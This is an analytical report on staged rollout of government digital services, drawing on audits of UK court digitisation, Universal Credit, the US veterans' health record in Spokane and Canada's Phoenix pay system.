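On either reading, the fault affected few cases, as HMCTS had maintained. But the result does not justify the 2024 check, because HMCTS could not have known it from 109 cases. A rehearing is also an incomplete remedy, because benefit appeals were taking 37 weeks in 2025-26. Unless the tribunal gave these cases priority, someone wrongly refused a benefit in 2021 could have waited most of another year for the right decision.

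HMCTS wrote that none of the issues it dealt with that year, including this one, was a significant control failure. For the same year, the government's internal auditors rated its governance and controls "limited" overall. The rating was low partly because the auditors had concentrated on areas that managers considered risky, but they singled out the design and consistent operation of HMCTS's checks as needing attention.

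### Missing documents in the family courts

The BBC's sources also described a different fault in the family courts. They said that over 4,000 documents had once disappeared from the files of hundreds of public family law cases, in which a local authority may ask to take a child into care. The BBC understood that HMCTS had discovered this fault in 2023, possibly some years after it began, and had since resolved it. The sources said nobody had investigated whether it changed any outcomes.

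These claims rest on the BBC's sources. HMCTS declined to comment further on them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts service accused of taking "several years" to react to IT bug*. The Ministry of Justice did not tell the BBC whether the fault had affected emergency child protection cases. In September 2025, Sackman said that HMCTS had found no effect on judicial decisions in the civil and family courts, and that the full bundles local authorities supplied reduced the risk.

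Because of those bundles, 4,000 missing documents do not necessarily mean 4,000 errors by judges. The bundles offer less protection in an emergency, when lawyers may have only hours to prepare. The review of 700,000 cases cannot resolve the question because it covered benefit and child support appeals. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, asked for an investigation specifically into emergency child protection.

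### The decision not to tell judges

HMCTS's managers decided not to tell judges and lawyers because doing so would be "more likely to cause more harm than good", according to the leaked report quoted by the BBC. There is a case for this decision. The fault was rare, and a general warning could have led thousands of people to doubt sound decisions. Some would have applied for new hearings, adding to the wait for everyone else.

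HMCTS was relying on the people at each hearing to notice missing documents, but it kept the fault from them, so they had no particular reason to check. Managers could have warned the judges without writing to any appellants. A judge who knew of the fault could have spent a minute or two at the start of the hearing reading out the list of documents and asking the appellant whether anything was missing. This would have protected people whose cases were still open, and HMCTS would have learned more about how often the fault occurred from each document found this way.

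HMCTS also decided the impact was too low to report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. All five incidents it did report in 2025-26 involved someone seeing information they should not have, and one potentially affected only a single person. When a judge does not see information they should have, the person harmed is much less likely to find out, and an agency can more easily classify the impact as low.

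Employees told the BBC of a "culture of cover-ups", and some compared the affair to the Post Office's Horizon scandal. The known facts also fit a less deliberate explanation, that managers accepted a convenient result from a small check and then saw no reason to alarm anyone. Sackman refused to publish the internal report because the ministry does not release whistleblowing investigations, so it is hard for outsiders to judge between the two explanations. But she said ministers had asked HMCTS to revise its criteria for deciding whether to tell people that a technical problem has affected them.

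Sackman ruled out a pause in digitisation and described technical challenges as an inevitable part of it. The Bar Council's chair, Barbara Mills, wanted an audit of all the ministry's IT systems and said they must be "fit for purpose before they are implemented". Mills has the better argument about this fault, because two simulated users could have exposed it before launch. But testing will not find every fault, and warning judges early about those that remain would take very little effort.

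## Surveys and evaluations of court users: who benefited and who was heard

The Ministry of Justice asked members of the public what the new services were like to use, and most answered favourably. Neither the auditors of Common Platform nor HMCTS asked the public. The auditors relied mainly on court staff, judges and lawyers, and HMCTS searched its own case records for hidden documents.

The main source is the Digital Services Evaluation of September 2025. It combined surveys, interviews and case data, according to *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many*, a summary by Frontier Economics, one of the two firms that carried out the evaluation. In March 2026 Pilling and colleagues used the evaluation and seven other strands of research to judge whether digitalisation had met its aims in the civil and family courts and the tribunals.

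### Easier applications and shorter cases

The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Digitalisation* (2026), a technical appendix, reports that 4,595 people who had submitted their own case completed the public survey, in two rounds of research between September 2022 and April 2024. They had used the services for divorce, probate (the legal right to deal with a dead person's estate), money claims, or appeals about benefits and child support. A separate survey covered 2,297 legal professionals, and researchers interviewed 142 users, lawyers, judges and staff.

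Of the public users, 78 per cent were satisfied with the service and 12 per cent were dissatisfied. Most found it easy to start a case (86 per cent) and to submit documents online (74 per cent). The information they received gave 88 per cent a good idea of what to expect, and 69 per cent thought HMCTS had handled their case fairly. Only 3 per cent withdrew their case.

People also chose the online services when they had an alternative. In the third quarter of 2019, 40 per cent of people applying for probate without a lawyer did so online. By the second quarter of 2025, 81 per cent did, although they could still use paper. This rise is better evidence of quality than the rise among lawyers, from 10 to 75 per cent between mid-2020 and early 2021, when HMCTS made the service compulsory for them.

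Most kinds of case also became shorter, though damages claims did not. Divorces reached the decree nisi, the first of two court orders, 12 per cent sooner. Probate cases handled by lawyers took 44 per cent less time, and money claims reached a first full hearing 57 per cent sooner.

The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) is more critical of the reforms overall, but it agrees about the application forms. The council, which studies how people challenge official decisions, called the online forms for benefit and immigration appeals the most successful of HMCTS's new digital processes. It reported over 85 per cent satisfaction with online benefit appeals.

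Pilling and colleagues concluded in their summary that there was "strong evidence" that digitalisation had helped make the system just, proportionate and accessible for the public, but their detailed results are more qualified. They divided the aims of the reform into eight causal pathways, and each pathway into hypotheses. They rated support for a hypothesis as strong if it passed a test that a false one would be very unlikely to pass, and failed none that a true one would have to pass. For public users, the only pathway with strong support was the claim that a choice of online and paper routes had let people help themselves with less effort. Six had moderate support, and the claim that the reforms made the best use of judges' time had limited support.

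The evaluators gave each pathway the most common grade among its hypotheses, so a rejected hypothesis might not affect the overall grade. They graded the claim that "no one is left behind" as moderate, even though they rejected the hypothesis that the new services had neither created nor worsened disadvantage for any group. The evidence that it became easier to start a case is strong, but the evidence that the whole system became more accessible to everyone is therefore weaker than the summary suggests.

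### No record of how the old services performed

HMCTS launched many services before it had measured the ones they replaced. The charity Transform Justice and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, complained about this, and the Law Society also wanted HMCTS to measure the effect on justice as well as on efficiency. HMCTS's early plans did not specify what data it would need, and the data it had was often poor or hard to access. It has since improved its data, but it can no longer survey people in 2015 about the paper system they were using.

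Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much the software improved speed. Comparing online cases with paper cases does not solve this, because simple cases are more likely to go online. Suppose a court has 80 simple cases that take 10 weeks each and 20 complex ones that take 30, for an average of 14 weeks. If all the simple cases move online and nothing gets faster, the online average will be 10 weeks and the paper average 30. The online service will look fast, and the paper route will seem to have slowed down. The evaluators could not correct for this because HMCTS has no standard way of identifying complex cases.

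Overall durations are safer evidence, but other changes also affected them. No-fault divorce, introduced in April 2022, simplified the procedure just as online applications reached 95 per cent among people without lawyers. Some of the early gains in probate did not last. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation Data update annex* shows that online cases were still quicker than paper ones, but average durations had risen since the reform for at least some applicants. The rollout was part of the cause. In Legal Futures' *Probate staff “did not understand” digital processes, minister admits*, Sarah Sackman conceded that HMCTS had no way to train staff comprehensively when it digitised probate, and that huge delays followed. She said HMCTS now tests and rolls out services differently.

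A missing baseline also weakens staged release. The criterion for Common Platform was that the new system must not make the service worse, and nobody can apply a criterion like that without knowing how well the old system worked.

### Longer waits for ethnic minority users

Staged release helped HMCTS find one kind of harm that complaints would probably never have revealed. The reforms introduced a voluntary questionnaire about age, sex, ethnicity, disability and language, and HMCTS used the answers in its access to justice assessments to compare how different groups fared. The probate and divorce assessments found that ethnic minority users waited longer, which HMCTS reported to MPs in 2023. An applicant who waits twenty weeks cannot tell that others wait sixteen, so only a comparison of many cases can reveal the difference.

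By November 2023, HMCTS had designed changes to both services in response (HMCTS, 2023). A later assessment found that immigration appeals managed in Birmingham took much longer than some others, and that some users lacked information about timelines (HMCTS, 2024). HMCTS has therefore used live data to detect and address unequal treatment, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. But it was slow to do so. Probate went national in 2020 and divorce in 2021, so thousands of people had used the services before the changes came.

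Pilling and colleagues found the same pattern in other services, where cases took longer on average for people from ethnic minorities and people whose main language was not English or Welsh. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation Probate* also found that in 2024 and early 2025, 80 per cent of people whose main language was not English or Welsh applied for probate online, compared with 87 per cent of people whose main language was. In benefit appeals there was almost no gap (90 against 91 per cent), so language alone cannot explain the difference in probate.

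These applicants may wait longer because they more often have complex cases, such as those where the dead person owned property abroad, and the online service cannot handle some of these. If so, the longer wait is partly a result of what HMCTS chose to build first. Language is also a barrier, since HMCTS offers the services only in English and Welsh. The paper forms were only in those languages too, so the reform did not create this problem. But if everyone else's case gets faster, people who cannot use the online service fall further behind even when their own wait stays the same.

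The questionnaire began with the reforms, so nobody can tell whether these differences existed before the software. People who apply for a divorce on paper do not receive the questionnaire. The version for benefit appeals has no question about disability, although many of those appeals concern disability benefits. The appeal form does have one, but the evaluators could not use the answers in the same way, so they could not say whether disabled appellants did worse online than on paper.

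### Complex cases and services that were only partly digital

Lawyers, judges and court staff liked the idea of digital courts but had trouble with the software. According to the Law Gazette, the 2025 evaluation found that lawyers were slow to adopt the services until HMCTS made them compulsory, and that some then went back to other methods. About 20 per cent of respondents had moved cases offline. In damages claims, the online share of claims fell from 73 to 59 per cent in less than a year while the service was compulsory, and most claims with more than three parties could not use it at the time of the research. In a 2023 survey of over 700 solicitors, the Law Society's *Online court services* found that three of the new portals were adding to delays.

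Many of these problems occurred where a digital service stopped and an older process took over. Staff in the benefits tribunal managed cases in Core Case Data but scheduled hearings in an older system, so they had to copy information between the two by hand. According to the Administrative Justice Council, many appeals still had to move offline because the system could not correct a mistake, update someone's contact details or add a representative. The council also heard that appellants could upload only a limited number of pages of a medical report, a serious restriction in a disability appeal.

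About 70 per cent of the lawyers surveyed said they had made errors in the online system, compared with about 10 per cent of members of the public who used the probate, money claims and benefits services. Lawyers handle more cases, and harder ones, so they have more chances to make mistakes, and they are also more likely to notice them. Most of the benefit appellants who reported an error said they had misunderstood the question.

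### People who gave up

The public survey covered only people who had submitted a case, so it missed anyone who abandoned the form or decided not to start. If 1,000 people began a form and 200 gave up, a survey of the other 800 might find 78 per cent (624 people) satisfied. If none of the 200 who gave up was satisfied, the figure for everyone who began would be 62 per cent. The actual difference could be much smaller or larger, because nobody knows how many people gave up.

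The National Digital Support Service helps people use the online forms. Of the users surveyed, nearly all of them benefit appellants, 18 per cent said they would not have submitted the form at all without its help, and another 19 per cent said they would have managed only on paper. Without the service, the first group would have been missing from the statistics, as similar people who never heard of it presumably are. An early pilot of face-to-face help reached 738 people, according to Good Things Foundation's *HMCTS Digital Support Service*. HMCTS (2026) later had researchers evaluate the national service in three phases so that it could use their findings during the rollout, which is a better design than evaluating the programme only after it has closed.

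People also drop out after they have submitted an appeal. The survey's 3 per cent withdrawal rate may be an underestimate, because people who lost interest in their case were probably less likely to respond. In the immigration tribunal, 28 per cent of cases ended in withdrawal between July and September 2025. The Administrative Justice Council found that HMCTS does not routinely record why people withdraw or stop taking part. Some appellants withdraw for good reasons, such as an acceptable offer from the department, while others may be exhausted or confused. The council wants HMCTS to ask people for their reasons when they withdraw.

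People can also be satisfied with a service that has seriously harmed them. A benefit appellant whose medical letter never reached the judge's screen may have found the website clear and the staff polite. Among users who felt fully informed, 93 per cent were satisfied with the service, against 40 per cent of those who felt uninformed, but these figures do not measure whether the tribunal had all the evidence.

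### Who took part in the research

Each study reached some people and missed others.

| Research | Who took part | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of public users, 2022–24 | 4,595 people who had submitted their own case | People who gave up before submitting |
| Survey of digital support users | 534 people who had received help | People who never found the service |
| Vulnerability Study, 2023 | 120 vulnerable adults with a recent legal problem | Users of services that HMCTS had yet to finish |
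| Implementation interviews, 2025 | 59 HMCTS staff and 9 judges and magistrates | The public and their lawyers |
| Administrative Justice Council review | Judges, staff, officials and advisers, plus 48 written responses | Appellants themselves |

The Vulnerability Study included people who had stayed away from the courts. Some thought a case would be frightening or too expensive, and some could not follow the legal language on official websites. But the researchers did not select participants for having tried a new service, and many services were unfinished at the time. Research on the new services covered people who had got through the form, and research on those who had not got that far was mostly about the justice system in general, so hardly anyone studied people who had tried a new service and failed.

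The Administrative Justice Council spoke to advisers instead of appellants because an appellant's opinion of a tribunal depends so much on whether they won, and because it thought HMCTS was better equipped to interview appellants. It acknowledges that it therefore did not capture the experience of people without a representative. This was a reasonable choice for a small group of volunteers, but advisers, judges and officials all described unrepresented people as struggling most.

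### Whose feedback reached the designers

HMCTS focused on public users at first, and some staff and judges thought they lost out as a result. The results fit that view, since the public liked the forms but court staff had to work with awkward systems behind them. As the programme went on, influence depended more on rank. One senior judge told the evaluators of having "a hotline straight to the top" when something went wrong, but said others did not. Judges who joined later had fewer chances to comment, and court staff again complained of slow responses to the errors they reported, partly because technical teams were overstretched.

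Before the pandemic, HMCTS sent "floor walkers" to newly launched sites to watch staff at work and collect their comments. During the pandemic it replaced these visits with online calls, and more of the corrections then came late. A visitor to a court office can see a clerk keeping a private spreadsheet because the system cannot do something, but on a call the clerk has to think to mention it.

Some comments concerned the kind of conflict that may have hidden documents in Core Case Data. Pilling and colleagues record worries that data could be lost because the system did not support several users updating it at once, and give the employment tribunals as an example. In February 2025, a month after HMCTS applied its final fix, officials at the Department for Work and Pensions told the Administrative Justice Council that the system did not warn them when several people were working on the same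 case, so they coordinated through Microsoft Teams chats. The fix may have removed the danger without adding a warning, but staff evidently still had to be careful.

### The minimum viable product and the recommendation for more iteration

Many judges and staff did not know what a minimum viable product was. Judges expected a new service to show HMCTS's best work, and "minimum" suggested something unstable. People unfamiliar with agile development thought they had received a faulty product and took less interest in later versions. Pilling and colleagues treat this largely as a failure of communication, but that is only partly convincing. Explaining that the software is meant to be unfinished does little to help a judge who has to adjourn a hearing because nobody can find a document. Most of the lawyers, judges and staff in the 2025 evaluation also thought HMCTS had introduced services and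 made them compulsory too early, without testing them enough.

HMCTS described its approach as agile but fixed its deadlines and budgets in advance, as in a waterfall project. Staff said that the need to show progress to secure funding had contributed to premature launches. The programme released services in steps, but it could not easily reschedule a step based on what it had learned from the previous one.

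The evaluators conclude that slower, "more iterative" development might have worked better. They had no court developed that way for comparison, so the recommendation rests on hindsight, much of it from the 68 implementation interviews. Of those interviewees, 38 had helped design or build the services. Staff did say that rollout went well where Core Case Data was already mature, but their example was divorce, one of the first two services to use it.

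More iteration would probably help with unreliable software and missing features, provided HMCTS waited for each version to work before extending it. Lawyers and judges agreed that the services had improved steadily, and use grew most where HMCTS responded quickly to complaints. But more iteration could make some other problems worse. Staff were already tired of constant changes, and a training guide for financial cases after divorce soon went out of date because the service kept changing. HMCTS also learned only after building its first services that many needed the same basic tools, and by then teams had built their own. One staff member thought HMCTS should have identified and built those tools first, which supports planning more.

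The judges asked for a test environment where they could practise without touching real cases, because a mistake made while learning could affect a claimant or defendant. Their request had little to do with the number of cycles. The evaluators accepted the idea and recommended dummy cases for future training. A test environment would have protected people from the first day, and its cost looks small compared with that of the whole programme.

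Iteration also will not help people whom the designers never hear from. The same Department for Work and Pensions officials suggested including appellants by letting them see a read-only version of their own case file, which the officials thought would reduce confusion and stop important documents from being overlooked. An appellant who can see which documents the tribunal holds can notice when one is missing, and has good reason to report it.

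## Audits of benefits, payroll and hospital systems released in stages

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a long record of staged release. Its main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, combines six means-tested benefits into one monthly payment and goes to about 8 million households. The National Audit Office has reported on it repeatedly since 2013, so readers can follow the programme through failure, repair and expansion. American auditors have examined a hospital records system that began at a single site, and Canadian auditors have examined a payroll system whose managers cancelled the pilot.

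### The first agile programme on this scale

In late 2010 the department decided to build Universal Credit with agile methods, largely to save time. It wanted to open the benefit nationally in October 2013, and it estimated that waterfall development, which would have to wait for the final policy, could not deliver before April 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), the department could not tell auditors how it had chosen the October 2013 date. The timetable left the department little time to act on anything it learned.

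No British government body had tried agile on a programme as large as Universal Credit. The department put its cost at £2.2 billion, while the 24 agile projects elsewhere in government for which the auditors had costs totalled £25.7 million. More than 1,000 people eventually worked on Universal Credit, using methods that usually suit small teams, under contracts and approval rules that predated the move to agile. In January 2012 the department moved to "Agile 2.0", a mixture of agile and waterfall.

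The Cabinet Office maintained that the department had never properly adopted agile before 2013. That may be true, and it would make Universal Credit poor evidence against the method. But if supporters can say that every failed project wasn't properly agile, no failure will count against agile. A department deciding whether to use it needs to know how often similar organisations manage to do it properly.

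The team was also slow to report problems. Reviewers in 2012 described a "fortress" mentality and a culture of "good news" reporting. The department did not fully carry out two-thirds of the recommendations it received that year from internal auditors and the Major Projects Authority, the government's reviewer of large projects. In February 2013 the authority raised such serious concerns that its head took over the programme for a 13-week "reset". The department had spent £303 million on IT and soon wrote off £34 million of the resulting software.

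Parliament was slow to learn of the reset. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) recounts that the minister in charge, Iain Duncan Smith, did not mention it in his evidence to a committee of MPs that July. In September, on the day the auditors published their findings, he told the Commons that Universal Credit would be on time and on budget.

### A pilot for the simplest claims

The department opened its pilot in Ashton-under-Lyne, near Manchester, in April 2013. In 2011 it had planned to start in four places with almost every kind of claimant, including couples, disabled people and people who needed help with rent. Instead it started in Ashton alone and accepted only single, childless people who were unemployed and fit for work, had a bank account and were not homeless. It had not finished its operational tests when the pilot opened, so it completed them while real people were claiming.

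Starting with simple cases limited the damage an error could do, and staff could check payments by hand. But the results were a poor guide to how other claimants would manage. More than 90 per cent of the first claimants started their claims online, against a target of 50 per cent. Five years later, when the new service accepted all kinds of claimant, a departmental survey found that only 54 per cent had managed to claim online without help and that 25 per cent had been unable to submit a claim online. The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, but staffing based on the early figure would have left far too few people to help claimants.

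After the reset, the department kept the older software running for simple claims. *Universal Credit* (National Audit Office, 2014) describes this "live service" as a way to "test and learn" about processes and policy. Meanwhile, the department's own programmers built a replacement for everyone, the "full service". By March 2018 the department had spent £837 million on the live service, including running costs, and planned to reuse very little of it. The auditors thought the live service cost more than waiting for the new system would have, but accepted that it gave the department a chance to learn.

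The live service at least kept the early trouble small. The original timetable had almost a million people receiving Universal Credit by February 2014, but Timmins puts the actual number below 5,000.

### Expanding at 74 per cent

The full service reached its first jobcentres in May 2016 and then expanded to five to ten more each month. In January 2017 the department paid only 55 per cent of new claimants in full and on time. By September the figure had risen to 74 per cent. The department considered this good enough, and in October it increased the pace to about 55 jobcentres a month.

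The number of people paid late kept growing, even though the department had measured the problem and reduced the share of late payments before expanding, as a staged rollout should. Claims grew faster than the service improved. The National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) calculated that paying 74 per cent on time meant about 7,000 late claims a month at the time of the decision. By March 2018 the department was paying 79 per cent on time, but about 15,000 claims a month were late.

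In 2017 it paid around 113,000 new claims late, about a quarter of the total, by four weeks on average. Even payments that arrived on time took five or six weeks. Between January and October, about 10,000 households waited almost five months or more for their full payment. In September, around half of those who were not paid in full on time did receive part of their payment on time.

The average also concealed large differences between claimants.

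| What the claim included | Paid in full and on time, January 2017 | September 2017 | December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| Standard allowance only | 78% | 90% | 91% |
| Housing costs | 42% | 67% | 76% |
| Childcare costs | 37% | 55% | 68% |
| Extra money for limited capability for work | 5% | 24% | 33% |

When the department decided to speed up the rollout, three out of four claims that included a payment for illness or disability were still paid late or incompletely, often because the claimant was waiting for a medical assessment. An exit criterion based on the average allowed good results on simple claims to offset poor results on difficult ones. If the department had required a minimum for each type of claim, it would have had to fix the assessments first or admit that it was expanding without fixing them.

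Other conditions were not strictly enforced. In March 2018 the cost per claim was £699, still above the target the department had set for the faster rollout. The programme's board had also planned to wait until 80 per cent of claimants could prove their identity remotely. The board dropped that requirement in March 2018, when 38 per cent could do so online.

By June 2018 the auditors saw no practical alternative to continuing the programme. Jobcentres had changed their systems and working habits, and returning to the old benefits would have been complicated and expensive. The programme had become hard to reverse when only about a tenth of its eventual claimants had joined, as Collingridge warned could happen.

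### The argument over hardship

Staff had a good way to report faults, and in April 2018 alone they sent in more than 1,500 comments. Those the auditors met were positive about the response. The department was less receptive to councils, landlords and charities, which reported rising rent arrears, more demand for advice and, in at least some areas, more use of food banks. It acted on practical suggestions, for instance by building a website where social landlords could confirm a tenant's rent, but it tended to treat broader complaints as opposition to the policy.

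The Department for Work and Pensions did not accept that Universal Credit caused hardship. Claimants who could not manage until their first payment could ask for an advance, a loan that the department recovers from later payments, and it argued that nobody who took one should suffer hardship. A week before the auditors published their report, the department's own survey found that four in ten claimants were in financial difficulty.

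That survey is inconclusive, because many people are already in trouble when they apply for benefits. Nearly half of claimants had earned nothing in the three months before their claim, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2020). The auditors acknowledged that they could not count the people in hardship and that their evidence, drawn partly from visits to five areas, might not apply everywhere. The department pointed out that many of the auditors' sources were short of money themselves and were lobbying for changes.

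The rent figures suggest that both sides were partly right, because tenants were already in debt when they claimed and the wait for payment added to it. In a small analysis with one housing association, the department found that arrears began to grow before tenants claimed, rose steeply while they waited for the first payment and levelled off after 10 to 12 weeks. Later work with eight associations showed a similar pattern. The department could have learned this much sooner if it had collected such data from the first jobcentres instead of asking outside organisations to prove their case.

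Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said the department had not shown "the same commitment to listening and responding" to hardship as to pushing the rollout forward (National Audit Office). He also wrote to the work and pensions secretary, Esther McVey, that she had not proven her claim that Universal Credit was working. McVey replied in the Commons in July that the report could not have taken full account of three recent changes (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2018). The department had abolished a seven-day waiting period, made advances more generous and let people keep housing benefit for two extra weeks.

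She had a point, since an audit of a system that keeps changing always describes an earlier version. But the government had announced those changes after concerns grew and Parliament took an interest. The harm was noticed mainly through charities and MPs, while the department's formal feedback process was better at finding faults in screens and forms.

By February 2020 the department was paying 90 per cent of new claims in full and on time, having automated slow checks and sent claimants reminders by text. The National Audit Office credited the department for this improvement, which is the best evidence in these audits that iteration can repair a service. Even so, 312,000 claims were late in 2019 because many more people were claiming, and 105,000 households waited about 11 weeks or more for full payment.

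The improvements had come from fixing processes that affected large numbers of people. Claimants with learning disabilities, chaotic lives or little English still risked late payment, and the system had no marker to identify vulnerable people, so the department could not check nationally how they fared. It also had too little data on ethnicity to compare groups. Iteration was improving punctuality, which managers watched, but fraud and error had received less attention, and overpayments reached 9.4 per cent of spending in 2019-20, against a forecast of 6.4 per cent.

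### 2.4 million claims in under three months

The pandemic was an unplanned test of Universal Credit. Between 1 March and 26 May 2020, the department received 2.4 million new claims, with more than 100,000 on the busiest day. In February, 2.9 million people had been receiving the benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), the department suspended some of its controls to process claims quickly, online and without face-to-face meetings. People in need received prompt support, but fraud and error rose.

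The department concluded that the old benefits could not have coped. This is plausible, since an online service has advantages when offices are closed, but it is the department's own judgement about something that never happened. It is also evidence more about the finished product than about how the department built it. An online system built by waterfall might have done as well, if it had been ready.

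Staged release may have contributed by giving the department time to act on an audit recommendation. In 2018 the auditors recommended checking whether the systems could handle higher volumes before moving more people across. Partly because of this, the department slowed some of the transfers that October. If the programme had moved everybody by 2017, as first planned, the recommendation would have come too late.

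### Benefits that stopped when nobody claimed

The last stage was "managed migration", in which the department wrote to people on the old benefits and gave them three months to claim Universal Credit. If they did not, their old benefits stopped. The department tested the process with 1,848 claimants in 2022 and revised its letters before the national rollout began in April 2023.

The department had assumed that 3 per cent of households would not claim. By December 2023, 21 per cent of the cases it had closed, or 31,500 households, had not claimed. Nearly all of them had been receiving only tax credits, which topped up low wages or helped with the cost of children. The department told the auditors it was not concerned because it had received few complaints. The National Audit Office replied that there was little positive evidence that these people were getting what they were entitled to. People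 who misread the letter, or wrongly believed they earned too much to qualify, would have had no reason to complain.

The charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) criticised the department's use of "test and learn" here. It cited figures obtained by another charity, Z2K, showing that the people who did not move had been receiving about £300 a month on average. The department applied some of what it learned by adding a second reminder and commissioning more research. But it also raised its forecast of non-claimants to 26 per cent for people with only tax credits and kept increasing the number of letters. Raising the forecast made the plan match the results but did not establish whether those results were acceptable.

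The final figure was higher still, at 30 per cent. Of 651,000 households with only tax credits, 195,000 did not claim in time, according to the department's *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026). About one in ten of those 195,000 joined Universal Credit later.

Households with larger awards were more likely to claim, which suggests that many of those that did not claim could manage without the money. Some were about to retire or start a better job. But in a survey of people who had not claimed, 61 per cent said they had cut their spending to make up for the lost money, and 10 per cent said they had missed bills or rent. If the survey is representative, nearly 20,000 of the 195,000 households had done so. Nearly a fifth of respondents said they had not claimed partly because they expected the department to move them automatically.

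The government could no longer roll back the move to Universal Credit once it closed tax credits in April 2025. People could still apply for Universal Credit, but those who applied more than a month after their deadline could lose the top-up that protected others from a drop in income.

Most people on other benefits did claim. *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) reports that 241,064 households, 13 per cent of all those contacted by March 2026, had not claimed by the time their old benefits ended. Subtracting the tax credit group leaves just under 4 per cent for everyone else, almost exactly the revised forecast. The department was also more careful near the end, extending the deadline for closing the last two benefits to give vulnerable claimants more time (Markson, 2026, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*).

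### Medical orders in Spokane

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals for veterans, introduced a new electronic health record in October 2020 at its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, before using it at any other site. When the software could not match a doctor's order for a scan or referral to a valid destination, it sent the order to a queue that staff did not know about because the supplier, Cerner, had not told them. The doctor assumed the order had gone through, but the intended clinic did not receive it.

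The department's independent inspector general reported in July 2022 that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders in roughly its first eight months. Clinical reviewers had found that 149 patients were harmed. One was a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, whose order for psychiatric follow-up went into the queue. He later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and reached hospital in time.

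Dummy messages could have exposed this fault before launch, as they could have with the missing notifications in the Common Platform. Starting with one hospital still limited the harm, at least compared with a national launch. The department was slower to act on what it had learned. In February 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended postponing further sites until the department had dealt with serious test findings. The department delayed, but then opened four more sites in 2022 while many problems remained, and halted the rollout only in April 2023. Apart from one hospital it shares with the military, it opened no more sites until 2026, when it resumed the rollout in Michigan. Most American veterans' hospitals therefore never received the early versions, which is a strong argument for releasing in stages.

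The count of 149 is unusual because clinicians reviewed individual records and judged what had happened to each patient. British auditors had no comparable figure for people harmed by late Universal Credit payments, so the count does not show that the American system was more dangerous.

### Phoenix and the pilot that never happened

Canada's Phoenix pay system comes closer to a single launch. It was to pay about 290,000 federal employees, and officials had planned to try it first in one department. The Auditor General reported in 2018 that officials cancelled this pilot in June 2015 because the software had major defects and was unstable. They did not reschedule it because they decided that would delay the launch, even though the defects made a pilot necessary.

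Phoenix, which the Auditor General called an "incomprehensible failure", went live in two stages, in 34 departments and agencies in February 2016 and in another 67 that April. The eight weeks between them covered only about four fortnightly paydays, too little time to find errors, trace their causes and correct them before the second stage. To stay within budget and on schedule, managers had also removed or postponed functions that staff needed, including some for calculating back pay, and they had no adequate plan for returning to the old system. Tens of thousands of employees were paid too much, too little or nothing, and by mid-2017 the outstanding errors came to more than half a billion Canadian dollars.

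Phoenix is a good reason to hold a pilot, but it is weaker evidence that a pilot would have prevented the disaster, because the managers already knew about serious defects and went ahead. A trial in one department would probably have shown them more problems of the same kind. It would have helped only if somebody had the power to stop the launch and was willing to use it.

The Post Office's Horizon system recorded the accounts of British post office branches from 1999 onwards. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches noticed unexplained shortfalls almost at once and reported them, but the Post Office took the software's figures as correct and treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court found only in 2019 that bugs in the system could have caused shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the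 convictions by law in 2024.

An institution's willingness to believe its users probably matters more than the length of its release cycle. The Post Office could have acted on sub-postmasters' reports, but it used them against the people who made them. More pilots or release cycles would not have corrected that. The Department for Work and Pensions never did anything comparable, but it spent part of 2018 disputing reports of hardship that it had not investigated.

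### Iterative compared with what?

The slow rollout of Universal Credit probably spared a great many people hardship, because the original plan was never realistic. If the department had taken all new out-of-work claims from October 2013, as planned, it would have had to use software that could not identify potentially fraudulent claims and needed staff to do much of the work by hand. Even so, the rollout will have taken 15 years, almost nine more than intended, and Timmins writes that it caused "undoubted hardship".

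Universal Credit can also be compared with the older benefits, which did harm too. Timmins describes how tax credits, calculated on a year's income, led to £2.2 billion of overpayments in the first year, which families then had to repay. But the older benefits had processing targets of between five and 22 days, whereas everyone on Universal Credit waits at least five weeks. That wait is a policy decision, and better software could shorten only the delays beyond it. Hardship among early claimants is therefore only partly evidence about how the department released the system.

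A third alternative would have been to test the service for longer before anybody depended on it. Supporters of staged release seldom compare it with longer testing, though this is the most useful comparison for the faults in Spokane. Staff there needed to find out whether a message had arrived, which can be tested without real patients.

None of these audits compares a public service launched in stages with a similar one launched all at once. Universal Credit and Phoenix differ in country, purpose, budget and management, any of which might explain their different results. The department has evaluated the effects of Universal Credit's rules and the support that comes with it, but not of introducing it in stages. Using matched groups of claimants from early 2018, it found that single people without children were two percentage points more likely to have worked within six months on Universal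 Credit than on the old unemployment benefit, and single parents five points more likely than on the old benefits (National Audit Office).

In a staged rollout, people in offices that are still waiting can serve as a control group. The department largely wasted this opportunity. In 2018 the National Audit Office reported that the department had not completed planned evaluations for couples and families, because the way it had rolled out the live service left no suitable claimants to compare them with. After 2018 too few people were making new claims for the old benefits to provide a comparison. The food bank charity Trussell Trust attempted a comparison and found 27 extra food parcels for every additional 100 people on Universal Credit instead of the old benefits. It could not tell from its data whether the wait for the first payment was the cause.

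Auditors also tend to examine programmes that are large, expensive or in trouble. Suppose 10% of staged launches and 30% of single launches fail badly, and auditors investigate five failures of each kind. Readers would see five critical reports on each method and could not tell that single launches fail badly three times as often. More reports on troubled programmes would not help. Comparing the failure rates would require a list of all launches, including the successful ones.

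The audits are most precise about money. The National Audit Office put the forecast cost of implementing Universal Credit at £2,928 million, but in 2018 it could say no more about hardship than that the programme had adversely affected at least a significant minority of claimants. The law requires departments to account for their spending, but nobody had to keep a similar record of missed rent. As a result, every business case included the cost of slowing a rollout but left out the harm from going too fast, which fell largely on claimants, landlords and charities.

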